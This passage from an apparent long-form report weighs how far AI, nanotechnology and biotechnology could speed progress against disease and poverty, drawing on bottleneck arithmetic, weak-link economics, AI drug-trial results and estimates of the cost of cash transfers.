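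Some systems are too complex to predict. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, which involves predicting how three objects, such as stars, will move under each other's gravity. In chaotic systems like this, small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow very quickly. If the error doubles every day, measuring those conditions a thousand times more precisely gives only ten more days of useful prediction.

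People can also slow progress through laws, habits or the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fears have greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both technologies worked. An aligned AI would still face such obstacles, because it would not break laws or hurt people to get past them.

The last limit is physics. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

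Amodei expects intelligence to get around most of these limits eventually, and considers only the laws of physics absolute. For example, scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or help a government simplify its rules for drug trials.

Others have disagreed with him in both directions. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that human failings, institutions and laws will slow progress more than he thinks. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong forum discussion, asks how anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid these bottlenecks. Nobody can be confident of that, but it doesn't follow that a way around them will be found soon. Chaos and the speed of light rarely keep people poor or sick, so the disagreement is mainly about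 experiments, data and people. People are probably the hardest of these for a better inventor to get around.

### The arithmetic of waiting

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. In the usual form of Amdahl's law, if a fraction *p* of a job goes *s* times as fast, the whole job goes this many times as fast:

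1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes ten years, six of them spent thinking and four waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the six years shrink to 0.6 and the project takes 4.6 years, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast.

| Change to the project | Years thinking | Years waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Thinking is ten times faster | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 |
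| Thinking is infinitely fast | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Thinking is ten times faster and makes half the waiting unnecessary | 0.6 | 2 | 2.6 |

Speeding up thinking from ten times faster to infinitely fast saves only about seven months, while avoiding half the experiments saves two years. Once thinking is fairly fast, an AI would therefore help more by choosing better experiments than by thinking even faster.

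Amdahl's law also describes one project at a time. With enough laboratories, copies of an AI could run a hundred such projects side by side, though each would still take 4.6 years.

It can be hard to tell how much of a scientific delay comes from the time people take to think of an idea. CRISPR, a method for editing genes, comes from a defence that bacteria use against viruses. Amodei points out that scientists had known about this defence since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. An observer in 2000 might have assumed that gene editing needed many more years of experiments, even though much of the delay came from not having that idea.

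### Weak links in the economy

Economists similarly ask how much more an economy can produce if machines make some tasks almost free while others stay slow. They call tasks that can hold back everything else "weak links". The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although nearly everything else worked.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019. They concluded that bottlenecks might restrain growth, but that growth could still become explosive if AI took over all the work of producing both goods and ideas. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, have since tried to put numbers on it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, begin with an extreme case in which AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else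 changes. GDP is then multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. When σ is zero, it can't make up for it at all, just as extra engines are no use to a car without wheels. When σ is 1 or more, an unlimited amount of one task is enough to make total output unlimited. The table gives the rise in GDP for software and for all thinking work that people could do at a computer.

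| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Thinking work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

With Jones and Tonetti's figure of 0.3, AI that did all desk work infinitely well would make the economy only about 19% bigger (they give 18%). But the calculation leaves out a lot, including displaced workers moving to other jobs and AI inventing things that would make building or nursing faster.

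Their full model does include invention, so better machines lead to more ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across private business since 1950, incomes in 2060 will be only 13% higher than on the present trend. If machines everywhere start improving as fast as computers have, growth will pass 6% a year by 2030 and approach 10% by 2040. Incomes would then become infinite before 2060 unless people always had to do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some work for decades, such as rewiring an old building or caring for a confused dementia patient overnight.

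Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. To find out which tasks machines had taken over in the past, they asked ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". Their two scenarios differ so much that the choice between them matters more than anything else in the model. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow, and so expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to different views about weak links.

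Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will not speed up until the vast majority of weak links are removed. For example, computers can already invert a matrix extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist (2026), in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, finds Jones's reasons strong and notes that Jones fully accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing rapidly.

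But GDP is a poor measure of progress against disease or war. A malaria vaccine that cost a dollar a dose would barely show up in GDP, yet it might save half a million lives a year. AI could therefore do a great deal about particular problems even if economic growth stayed modest, as long as it could remove the weak links in solving them.

### AI as normal technology

Even after an invention works, people have to start using it. *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, centres on this step. The two computer scientists, then at Princeton, use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed the world. They expect AI to take time to have its full effect, as electricity did. The first factories to adopt electricity mostly replaced a steam engine with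 one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after engineers had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole building.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate them with software. Developers create a language model, a company builds a code editor around it, and a few people use the editor to make simple apps. People might come to expect software tailored to each of them only in the last stage, when society adapts.

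Each stage limits the speed of progress, and the last is the least predictable because it often requires many people to change together. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from the delay is obvious. They add that in some fields the gains may cancel out, as when both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer arguments and the outcome is no fairer.

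They also distinguish between having access to AI and making real use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old by the standards of AI, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, but we can't tell from a count of users whether hospitals have reorganised their work.

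For the same reason, they don't think AI that improves its own design would make much difference. The obstacles are in hospitals, courts and government offices, and a better program can't remove them by itself. They admit that their whole argument might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself.

Kapoor and Narayanan have not changed their minds after the rapid progress of 2026. In May, they reported in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, accepted their view of its economic effects so far. American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, which fits their theory but would also fit the early years of a much faster change. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation to study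 such bottlenecks. They contrast their position with that of AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks, and link to Amodei's essay as an example. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who devotes a good part of the essay to bottlenecks. He disagrees with them mainly about how long the bottlenecks will last.

### A century of progress in a decade?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would require research effort to roughly double every year, reaching about 600 times its starting level by the end of the decade. The estimate allows for the fact that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and that researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work.

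They expect AI to match the research effort of all human scientists within about twenty years, and perhaps much sooner. In their cautious scenario, training runs then stop getting bigger and AI does not speed up its own improvement, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year. After ten years, that effort is about ten million times larger, which in their model gives more than 300 years' worth of progress in the decade.

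This counts only thinking, so they raise the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase to allow for experiments and equipment. That is still a thousand times less than the cautious scenario provides. But the margin helps only if extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, which it can't if experiments are a true weak link. In the ten-year project, the four years of waiting remain even if thinking becomes ten million times faster.

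One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's replies is that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth of progress could come mostly from fields such as mathematics and computer science. That may be right about progress in general, but it would do little for people with malaria. A better reply is that AI would change how people do experiments. It could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning the most informative ones. Companies would also have a strong reason to build more laboratories and staff them with robots.

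Their estimate of technological progress is therefore easier to accept than a similar estimate of progress in solving problems would be. They compare the coming decade to a version of the twentieth century in which the same inventions appeared but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People in that world would have the inventions of 2025 but far too little time to pass laws, train nurses and argue about who should pay.

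### When programmers got AI

Software is the best place to test these ideas, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's data on which AI tools developers used between 2022 and 2026.

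The study covered three generations of AI coding tools. The first is autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types. The second is agents that write and edit code while the person watches, and the third is agents that complete a whole task on their own.

Developers who adopt AI may be busier than those who don't, so a plain comparison would be misleading. The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who, by the same calendar week one year earlier, had been similarly active for twelve weeks. Using the earlier year avoided comparing adopters with people who were using another AI tool undetected. The researchers also checked that the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, and tested the method by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

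The gains shrank at every step from writing code to publishing a program:

| Stage of the work | Output with all three kinds of tool (1 = without AI) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model in which people still have to review the code and decide what to publish. The results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. With an elasticity that low, even an infinite supply of code would raise releases only by a limited amount if human effort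 at the later stages stayed the same.

Users seem to have gained even less. The researchers also found that the number of new apps rose overall across four large online stores, including Apple's and Google's. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase, and a growing share attracted almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, but the data can't show which.

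This is good evidence that a large gain in one step can produce a much smaller gain at the end, but it doesn't prove the ratio will stay at 180 to 30. The study didn't assign the tools at random, and earlier field experiments found that autocomplete raised productivity by about 26%, compared with 40% here. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. A team might put more improvements into each release, which a count of releases would miss. Most importantly, the limit comes from human review, and AI might take that over too, since each generation of tools has handled later stages of the work than the one before.

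Medicine and clean energy might do worse than software, because they need physical tests and official approval as well as review. But a single good release can matter more than a thousand ordinary ones. If one of the extra programs helped find a cure for malaria, a 30% rise would be a very poor measure of what AI had achieved.

### Would nanotechnology escape these limits?

A nanofactory would directly ease the physical bottleneck. If it worked as Drexler expects, a laboratory could make a new instrument overnight, and a country that needed solar panels would not have to build a factory first. Advocates could fairly say that a world with plentiful intelligence would lack this ability to make things quickly.

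But much of the delay has nothing to do with manufacturing. A nanofactory would not make mice breed faster, make chaotic systems predictable or persuade a regulator. A machine that could make almost anything, including weapons, might well face stricter rules than AI does. Nanotechnology would also have to get through the same bottlenecks before it could remove any of them, as CBN's slow experiments show.

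*The Singularity Is Far*, a 2008 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, expresses equal doubt about AI and nanotechnology. Aaronson thought that each depended on easier questions nobody had yet answered, and he guessed that human-level AI might take centuries or more. Michael Vassar replied in the comments that nanotechnology was different because it continued a long history of increasingly precise machining, and that once it was advanced enough, most of what its advocates hoped for would be ordinary engineering. Despite that history, nanotechnology has only just begun to place atoms reliably, while AI has advanced much faster than Aaronson expected.

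Suppose one of the four years of waiting in the ten-year project is spent building equipment, and a nanofactory would cut that year to almost nothing. The project would then take nine years with nanotechnology alone, 4.6 with AI that thinks ten times faster, and 3.6 with both. AI helps far more in this case. But nanotechnology would save about 10% of the original project's time and 22% of the time it takes with AI, so nanofactories would be more valuable in a world with AI.

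The result is very different for a job that is mostly construction, such as replacing a country's coal power stations. If planning takes one year and building takes nine, AI that makes the planning ten times faster cuts the total only from ten years to 9.1, while nanofactories that make the building ten times faster cut it to 1.9.

But AI might speed up building in other ways. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes an "industrial explosion", in which AI controls robots that mine materials, build factories and make more robots. The robots would multiply much as nanofactories are supposed to, though more slowly, and would use machinery that engineers already know how to make. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of a very drunk person, and people would have to build the first good ones. If good robots arrived before nanofactories,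 they would do much of the work for which nanofactories seem indispensable.

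## Which route would do most against disease?

About 60 million people died in 2023, according to *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025). Some of them had diseases that a cheap product already prevents or cures, but it didn't reach them. Others had diseases that nobody knows how to cure. AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology rank differently on delivering existing products and inventing new ones.

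### How much of the problem is delivery?

The table gives recent estimates, mostly from the World Health Organization (WHO), for seven causes of death that have cheap remedies.

| Cause | Deaths in a year | Cheap remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 1.23 million (2024) | a course of antibiotics |
| Diarrhoeal diseases | 1.2 million (2021) | clean water, oral rehydration salts |
| Hepatitis B | 1.1 million (2022) | a vaccine at birth |
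| HIV | 630,000 (2024) | daily pills, which control it without curing it |
| Malaria | 610,000 (2024) | bed nets, drugs, vaccines |
| Cervical cancer | 350,000 (2022) | a vaccine in childhood |
| Measles | 95,000 (2024) | a vaccine |

These add up to about 5 million deaths a year, or one in twelve, after allowing for people who had both tuberculosis and HIV. That is a minimum because it leaves out childhood pneumonia and many newborn deaths. High blood pressure also contributes to more than 10 million deaths a year, although pills for it cost a few cents a day, and tobacco contributes to more than 7 million. Including both would raise the total to perhaps a third of all deaths. But a blood pressure pill only lowers the risk of a stroke, and a smoker who knows the dangers may still fail to quit.

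*Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), a companion paper from the same study, uses a still broader definition. It reports that nearly half of the healthy years people lose are linked to risks they could in principle change, such as high blood sugar and dirty air.

Preventing most of the other deaths would require new inventions. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and dementia nearly 2 million, most of whom had no cheap cure available. But invention looks less important if we count years of life lost instead of deaths. A child who dies of malaria at two loses sixty years or more, while a man cured of cancer at 85 may die of heart disease at 88. Demographers have estimated that eliminating all cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy.

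### Amodei's forecast for biology

Amodei's essay contains the best-known forecast of what AI could do about diseases that still require new inventions. He expects powerful AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses," to bring as much progress in the 5 to 10 years after it arrives as human biologists would have made in 50 to 100. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to the essay, notes that this would include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

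Amodei bases his factor of ten on the history of discovery in biology. He thinks a small number of breakthroughs, perhaps one a year, drive most of the progress. Many are general tools, such as gene editing and cheap DNA sequencing. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. If so, millions of equally skilled AI researchers might make such discoveries ten times as often. He is very sceptical that AI could produce a hundred years of progress in one year, because experiments would still take time.

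In *From Machines of Loving Grace*, a set of notes on the essay, Lockwood calls the point about skill "a powerfully compelling argument". But there is another explanation for why some scientists make more than one great discovery. The first brings them better students, more money and a bigger laboratory, which make a second more likely. Copies of an AI would have the skill but would still need the laboratories.

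Discoveries can also take years to become cures. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published the chemical change that made mRNA vaccines practical in 2005, and the first such vaccine came into use in 2020. If AI made ten such discoveries in 2030 and each took as long to reach patients, the benefits would arrive in 2045. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on AI speeding up the later steps too.

### The first AI-designed drugs

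Rentosertib, from the company Insilico Medicine, is further along in testing than any other drug designed by AI for a target chosen by AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs that affects about 3 million people. Insilico's software searched data on diseased tissue and ageing, and identified a protein called TNIK as a possible target. Researchers had studied TNIK mainly in cancer. Other AI software then generated molecules that might block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company went from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate in about 18 months.

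*AI Meets IPF*, an account by Insilico's researchers, describes the first trial in patients. Doctors at 22 sites in China gave 71 people one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the doctors also measured how much air each patient could breathe out after a full breath. The 18 patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres on average, while the 17 on placebo lost 20.

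This is encouraging, because the older drugs only slow the decline. But the groups were very small. The 95% confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty in each average, ran from 11 to 186 millilitres for the highest dose and from −116 to 76 millilitres for placebo. By a rough calculation from these figures, the difference between the groups is 119 millilitres, give or take 130, so chance alone could explain it. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the results on quality of life were largely inconclusive.

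A larger trial is comparing rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for a year. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the first patient took the drug in September 2026, and the main results should come around October 2029. By then, the tests in patients will have taken more than six years, about four times as long as finding the target and choosing the drug.

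Ordinary research has also made progress in the meantime. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) notes that American regulators approved a rival drug, nerandomilast, in October 2025. A year later, *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reported that another, admilparant, had slowed the loss of lung capacity in a trial of about 1,255 people. The lower dose succeeded, but the result for the higher dose was not statistically significant. Trials are necessary because surprises like this happen.

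Isomorphic Labs, the drug company Hassabis founded to build on AlphaFold, is further behind. In January 2025 he hoped to have drugs in human trials by the end of that year. In November 2026 the company announced $5 billion in new funding and said its first programmes were still on their way to clinical trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

### Do AI-found drugs succeed more often?

New drugs usually go through three phases of human testing. Phase I mainly tests whether a drug is safe, phase II whether it seems to work, and phase III whether it works in a large group. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the results for drugs from AI companies. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives their totals, and *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* compares them with the usual rates.

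| Phase | AI-found drugs that succeeded | Usual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| I | 21 of 24 (about 87%) | 40–65% |
| II | 4 of 10 (40%) | about 40% |

If these rates held up, about 35 of every 100 AI-found drugs would get through both phases, compared with 16 to 26 of every 100 others. That would be a useful gain, but the evidence is weak. Four successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate from about 12% to 74%. The usual phase I rate is also uncertain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts it at about 70%, and a rate that high would remove much of AI's advantage.

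*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation for the pattern. Success in phase I depends largely on the molecule, and AI is good at designing molecules that the body absorbs and tolerates. Success in phase II depends on whether blocking the chosen target helps patients, which AI does not yet seem to predict better than people do. The critics cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* suspect that even the phase I result comes partly from choosing well-studied targets that were unlikely to cause unexpected problems.

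There have been clear failures too. Bilodeau (2026) mentions one in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* AI had identified the target for a drug to treat the nerve disease ALS, but the drug never got beyond an early trial. In September, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) reported in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that a review in a leading journal had called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". By then, venture capitalists had put more than $40 billion into the field. As of October, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug.

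The poor record of these drugs is weak evidence about what advanced AI could do, because companies designed most of them with systems much weaker than those of late 2026. A drug designed this year with the best current models would not have a phase III result for years, so it is too early to tell whether the newest AI does better.

### Where AI already helps patients

The evidence for AI is stronger in diagnosis. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. For half, two radiologists read each X-ray in the usual way. For the others, a specialised AI system scored each X-ray for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones.

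Screening with AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. In interim results, it also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Catching dangerous cancers that would otherwise appear between screenings matters most. These were 12% less common with AI, but chance could explain a difference of that size. Nobody yet knows whether screening with AI will reduce deaths.

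The saving in labour could matter more in countries with few radiologists, especially for tuberculosis. The WHO estimates that 10.7 million people fell ill with tuberculosis in 2024, but health services recorded only 8.3 million new diagnoses. Since 2021 the WHO has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for signs of the disease. A clinic with an X-ray machine and no radiologist can use this software to decide whom to test, though somebody still has to supply the antibiotics and make sure patients finish them.

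### Why trials are slow, and when they can be quick

Drug development takes about ten years, and Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) points out that much of the delay is deliberate, to make sure drugs are safe and effective. A trial has to include enough patients to distinguish the drug's effect from chance and last long enough for the effect to appear.

As a rule, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients. Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has a large effect. Its makers chose it with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, though they reject the label "AI drug". In its phase III trials, about 70% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12% on placebo. A dozen patients in each group would usually be enough to detect that difference.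 If the drug had raised the figure only from 12% to 17%, a trial would have needed nearly 800 in each group.

Even a drug that works this well needs a large trial to check its safety. About 3,000 people must take the drug for the trial to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in a thousand. Regulators also need time to review the results, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) expects their decision on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027.

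The quickest recent success was against Covid-19. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their vaccine in July 2020, with about 43,000 participants. By November, 170 of them had fallen ill with Covid-19, 162 on placebo and 8 on the vaccine. The FDA authorised the vaccine in December. The trial was quick because the vaccine worked very well and the disease was spreading fast. An equally effective drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would take much longer to test, because healthy volunteers develop the disease slowly.

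AI could shorten trials by finding drugs with large effects, or early signs in the blood that reliably predict later illness. It could also raise the success rate of trials by choosing better targets. If a hundred phase II trials now produce 40 successes, doubling that rate would produce 80 with the same hospitals and patients. This would be worth far more than designing each molecule a year sooner.

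Producing more candidates alone would help much less. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) argues that extra candidates would only lengthen the queue for phase II. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor whom Primack and Rychlewski consulted, expects AI to help with statistics and paperwork, but expects the hard work of recruiting patients at hundreds of hospitals to stay much the same. He may be too pessimistic about AI agents, which could do much of the negotiating and form-filling, but they couldn't provide the extra patients needed.

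### What would nanomedicine do?

Robert Freitas, one of the researchers now working on mechanosynthesis at CBN, has published the most detailed designs for medical nanorobots. In 1998 he described the "respirocyte", an artificial red blood cell about a thousandth of a millimetre across. It would be a hollow, diamond-like ball that stored oxygen under very high pressure and used tiny pumps to release it where the body needed it. Freitas calculated that it could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. An injection might keep a patient alive for hours after their heart stopped, while doctors repaired the damage.

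Freitas later designed the "microbivore", which would catch bacteria in the blood and digest them. It would break them down mechanically and with enzymes, so antibiotic-resistant bacteria should have no special defence against it. He also proposed a device that would enter a cell and replace its chromosomes, which might cure inherited diseases and some effects of ageing.

None of these devices exists. A respirocyte would contain about 18 billion precisely placed atoms, a billion times as many as the 18 in CBN's largest carbon pattern, and a single treatment would use an enormous number of respirocytes. Freitas's designs would also need trials in patients to find out whether the devices clogged small blood vessels, provoked the immune system or failed inside the body. A nanofactory could not shorten the time those problems take to appear.

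The nanotechnology that already helps patients is much simpler. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 use lipid nanoparticles, which are bubbles of fat about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across. Manufacturers mix four kinds of fatty molecule with mRNA, and the particles form by themselves, in varying sizes, without a machine placing any atoms. Cells take them in and use the mRNA to make a harmless piece of the virus, which trains the immune system. People have received billions of doses, which is evidence that very small things can be useful in medicine, but these particles are not a step towards building a respirocyte.

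### Biotechnology is already at work

The two malaria vaccines show what biotechnology can do against a disease of the poor. From 2019 to 2023, a pilot programme in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi gave the first, RTS,S, to about 2 million children. Deaths from all causes except injuries fell by 13% among children in the eligible age group, a large drop for a vaccine that is only moderately effective. The second vaccine, R21, costs less than $4 a dose, and a child needs four doses.

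The malaria vaccine RTS,S took more than thirty years to develop. A better designer might have shortened that, and AI could still help produce a vaccine that works for longer or needs only one dose. But the trials also took many years, and health workers now have to bring each child back for the later doses.

Gene editing has produced something closer to a cure. In the main trial of Casgevy, a treatment for the inherited blood disorder sickle cell disease, 29 of 31 patients had no severe pain attacks for at least a year. Doctors remove some of a patient's blood stem cells, edit them with CRISPR, use chemotherapy to destroy those still in the body, and return the edited cells. The American list price is $2.2 million. More than three-quarters of babies with sickle cell disease are born in sub-Saharan Africa, where few hospitals could perform the procedure, whatever the price. In the simple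 formula, Casgevy therefore has a very high technical share but an adoption share close to zero.

A simpler method may be on the way. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a rare and often fatal liver disorder. Their team made a gene editor for his particular mutation in about six months and used lipid nanoparticles to carry it to his liver, so he didn't need the chemotherapy and transplant that Casgevy requires. One patient is weak evidence, but an injection is much easier to deliver.

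Biotechnology has therefore begun to provide part of what Freitas wanted from his chromosome-replacing machines. This weakens the medical case for nanotechnology more than the case for AI, because better gene editors would leave less for nanorobots to do, and an AI could design those editors with only today's biotechnology.

### Should AI come before work on ageing?

Ageing raises the risk of most of the diseases that doctors can't yet prevent or cure, so slowing it might do more than curing any one of them. By a common estimate, about 100,000 people a day die of causes linked to ageing. Ben Goertzel has argued that the quickest way to help is to build strong AI first. A 2010 Fight Aging! post, *Artificial Intelligence and Engineered Longevity*, quotes him as believing that the human mind is the greatest limitation on the search for longer, healthier lives.

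The post agrees that strong AI would transform research, but argues that the main shortage is money. It claims that extensions of existing biotechnology could repair the damage that ageing causes, and that a fully funded programme could produce meaningful treatments in twenty to thirty years. It argues that strong AI was also a few decades away, so waiting for it would gain little and people would keep dying in the meantime.

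Suppose the direct route takes 25 years and AI makes research ten times faster. If people did nothing until AI arrived, the research would then take 2.5 years, so waiting would be quicker if AI arrived within 22.5 years. On that calculation, Goertzel's order looks better now than it did in 2010, because AI has advanced much faster than research on ageing. But the direct route never received full funding, so the forecast for it is untested.

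People can also pursue both AI and ageing research. If AI arrived in ten years and researchers had worked on ageing until then, 15 of the original 25 years of work would remain. AI would finish that in 1.5 years, rather than the 2.5 it would need to do all the work. Ten years of human effort would bring the treatment forward by only one year, but about 36 million people die of age-related causes each year.

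Early work is even more valuable if AI cannot speed it up. A study that follows volunteers for ten years will take ten years even if an AI designs it, so starting now could save the whole decade. Long studies of how people age, and large collections of their blood samples, are therefore the best projects to fund before advanced AI arrives. Insilico's researchers showed how AI can use such data when they chose TNIK after searching for genes linked to both ageing and scarring.

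### How the routes rank

Advanced AI ranks first for inventing new treatments by 2050, followed by biotechnology without AI and then molecular nanotechnology. AI ranks first because it could choose better targets and experiments, though trial results have not yet confirmed this. It could do little without biotechnology's tools, so much of the credit belongs to both. Nanorobots might eventually do things no drug can, but they would need both a nanofactory and years of trials before 2050. Biotechnology ranks first over the next ten years because most of the drugs patients will get by 2036 are already in development.

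Biotechnology would help most in delivering treatments that already exist, followed by AI and then nanotechnology. Vaccines that need fewer doses and drugs that last for months reduce health workers' workload, and the malaria programme has measured the lives saved. AI is close behind because it can read X-rays where there is no radiologist, and it could overtake biotechnology if it could do more of a clinic's work. A nanofactory that made medicines on the spot would help remote hospitals, but the drugs for tuberculosis and diarrhoea are already cheap. For those diseases, paying more nurses would probably save more lives in the next few years than any of the three technologies.

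## Which route would do most against poverty?

Poverty, like much disease, already has a known remedy. Giving a poor family money can lift it out of poverty, at least for a while. Economists estimate that doing this for nearly everyone in extreme poverty would cost about 0.3% of the world's annual output. This makes poverty a difficult case for people who rank AI first.

### How many people are poor?

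The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) counts 811 million people, one in ten, who live on less than $3.00 a day. The Bank adjusts for local prices, so $3 means what that sum would have bought in the United States in 2021. Before 2025 it used a line of $2.15 at 2017 prices. Our World in Data points out that after the switch, the new figures showed higher incomes but also more extreme poverty. This happened because the line went up by more than the incomes of many poor people.

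The poverty rate has not fallen since 2019. If it had kept falling as it did from 2000 to 2013, 243 million fewer people would be poor today. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) adds that over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is increasing, often because of conflict and weak government.

Most poor adults who can work already do. Their employment rate is only six percentage points below that of other adults, but they earn far less. The World Bank estimates that getting 75% of working-age adults in poor households into work would cut extreme poverty by a fifth. Paying poor workers what similar workers earn elsewhere could cut it by nearly half. A new technology would therefore help most by raising what people earn for their work.

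### The price of ending it with cash

The simplest way to estimate the cost of lifting everyone to the poverty line is to add up how far each poor household falls below it. On the older line of $2.15 a day, the total is about 0.08% of world GDP. But nobody knows what each household lives on, because surveys typically cover no more than one person in 10,000.

Suppose two families have the same mud walls and the same number of children, but one lives on $1.50 per person a day and the other on $2.50. An official who can't tell them apart has to give both 65 cents per person a day to lift the first to the $2.15 poverty line, so half the money goes to a family that was not poor.

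Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to keep this waste low. Their software uses surveys to learn how living standards vary among households with the same visible features, such as the material of the roof, and sets a payment for each combination of features. It is designed to reduce the total shortfall below the poverty line, not the number of poor people. A programme judged only by the number of poor people could do well by helping those just below the line and ignoring the poorest.

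The expanded version of their paper, *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), covers 34 countries with 76% of the world's extremely poor people. Cutting the poverty rate there from 13% to 1% would cost $211 billion a year, about a fifth of the cost of paying everyone an income equal to the poverty line. The worldwide estimate is $304 billion, or 0.28% of GDP. Using the $3 poverty line raises costs by 64%, or to roughly $500 billion worldwide if the same ratio held everywhere. Spending on alcoholic drinks is about seven times an earlier, very similar estimate, according to Levitt's *What a Moonshot to End Extreme Poverty Would Cost* (2026).

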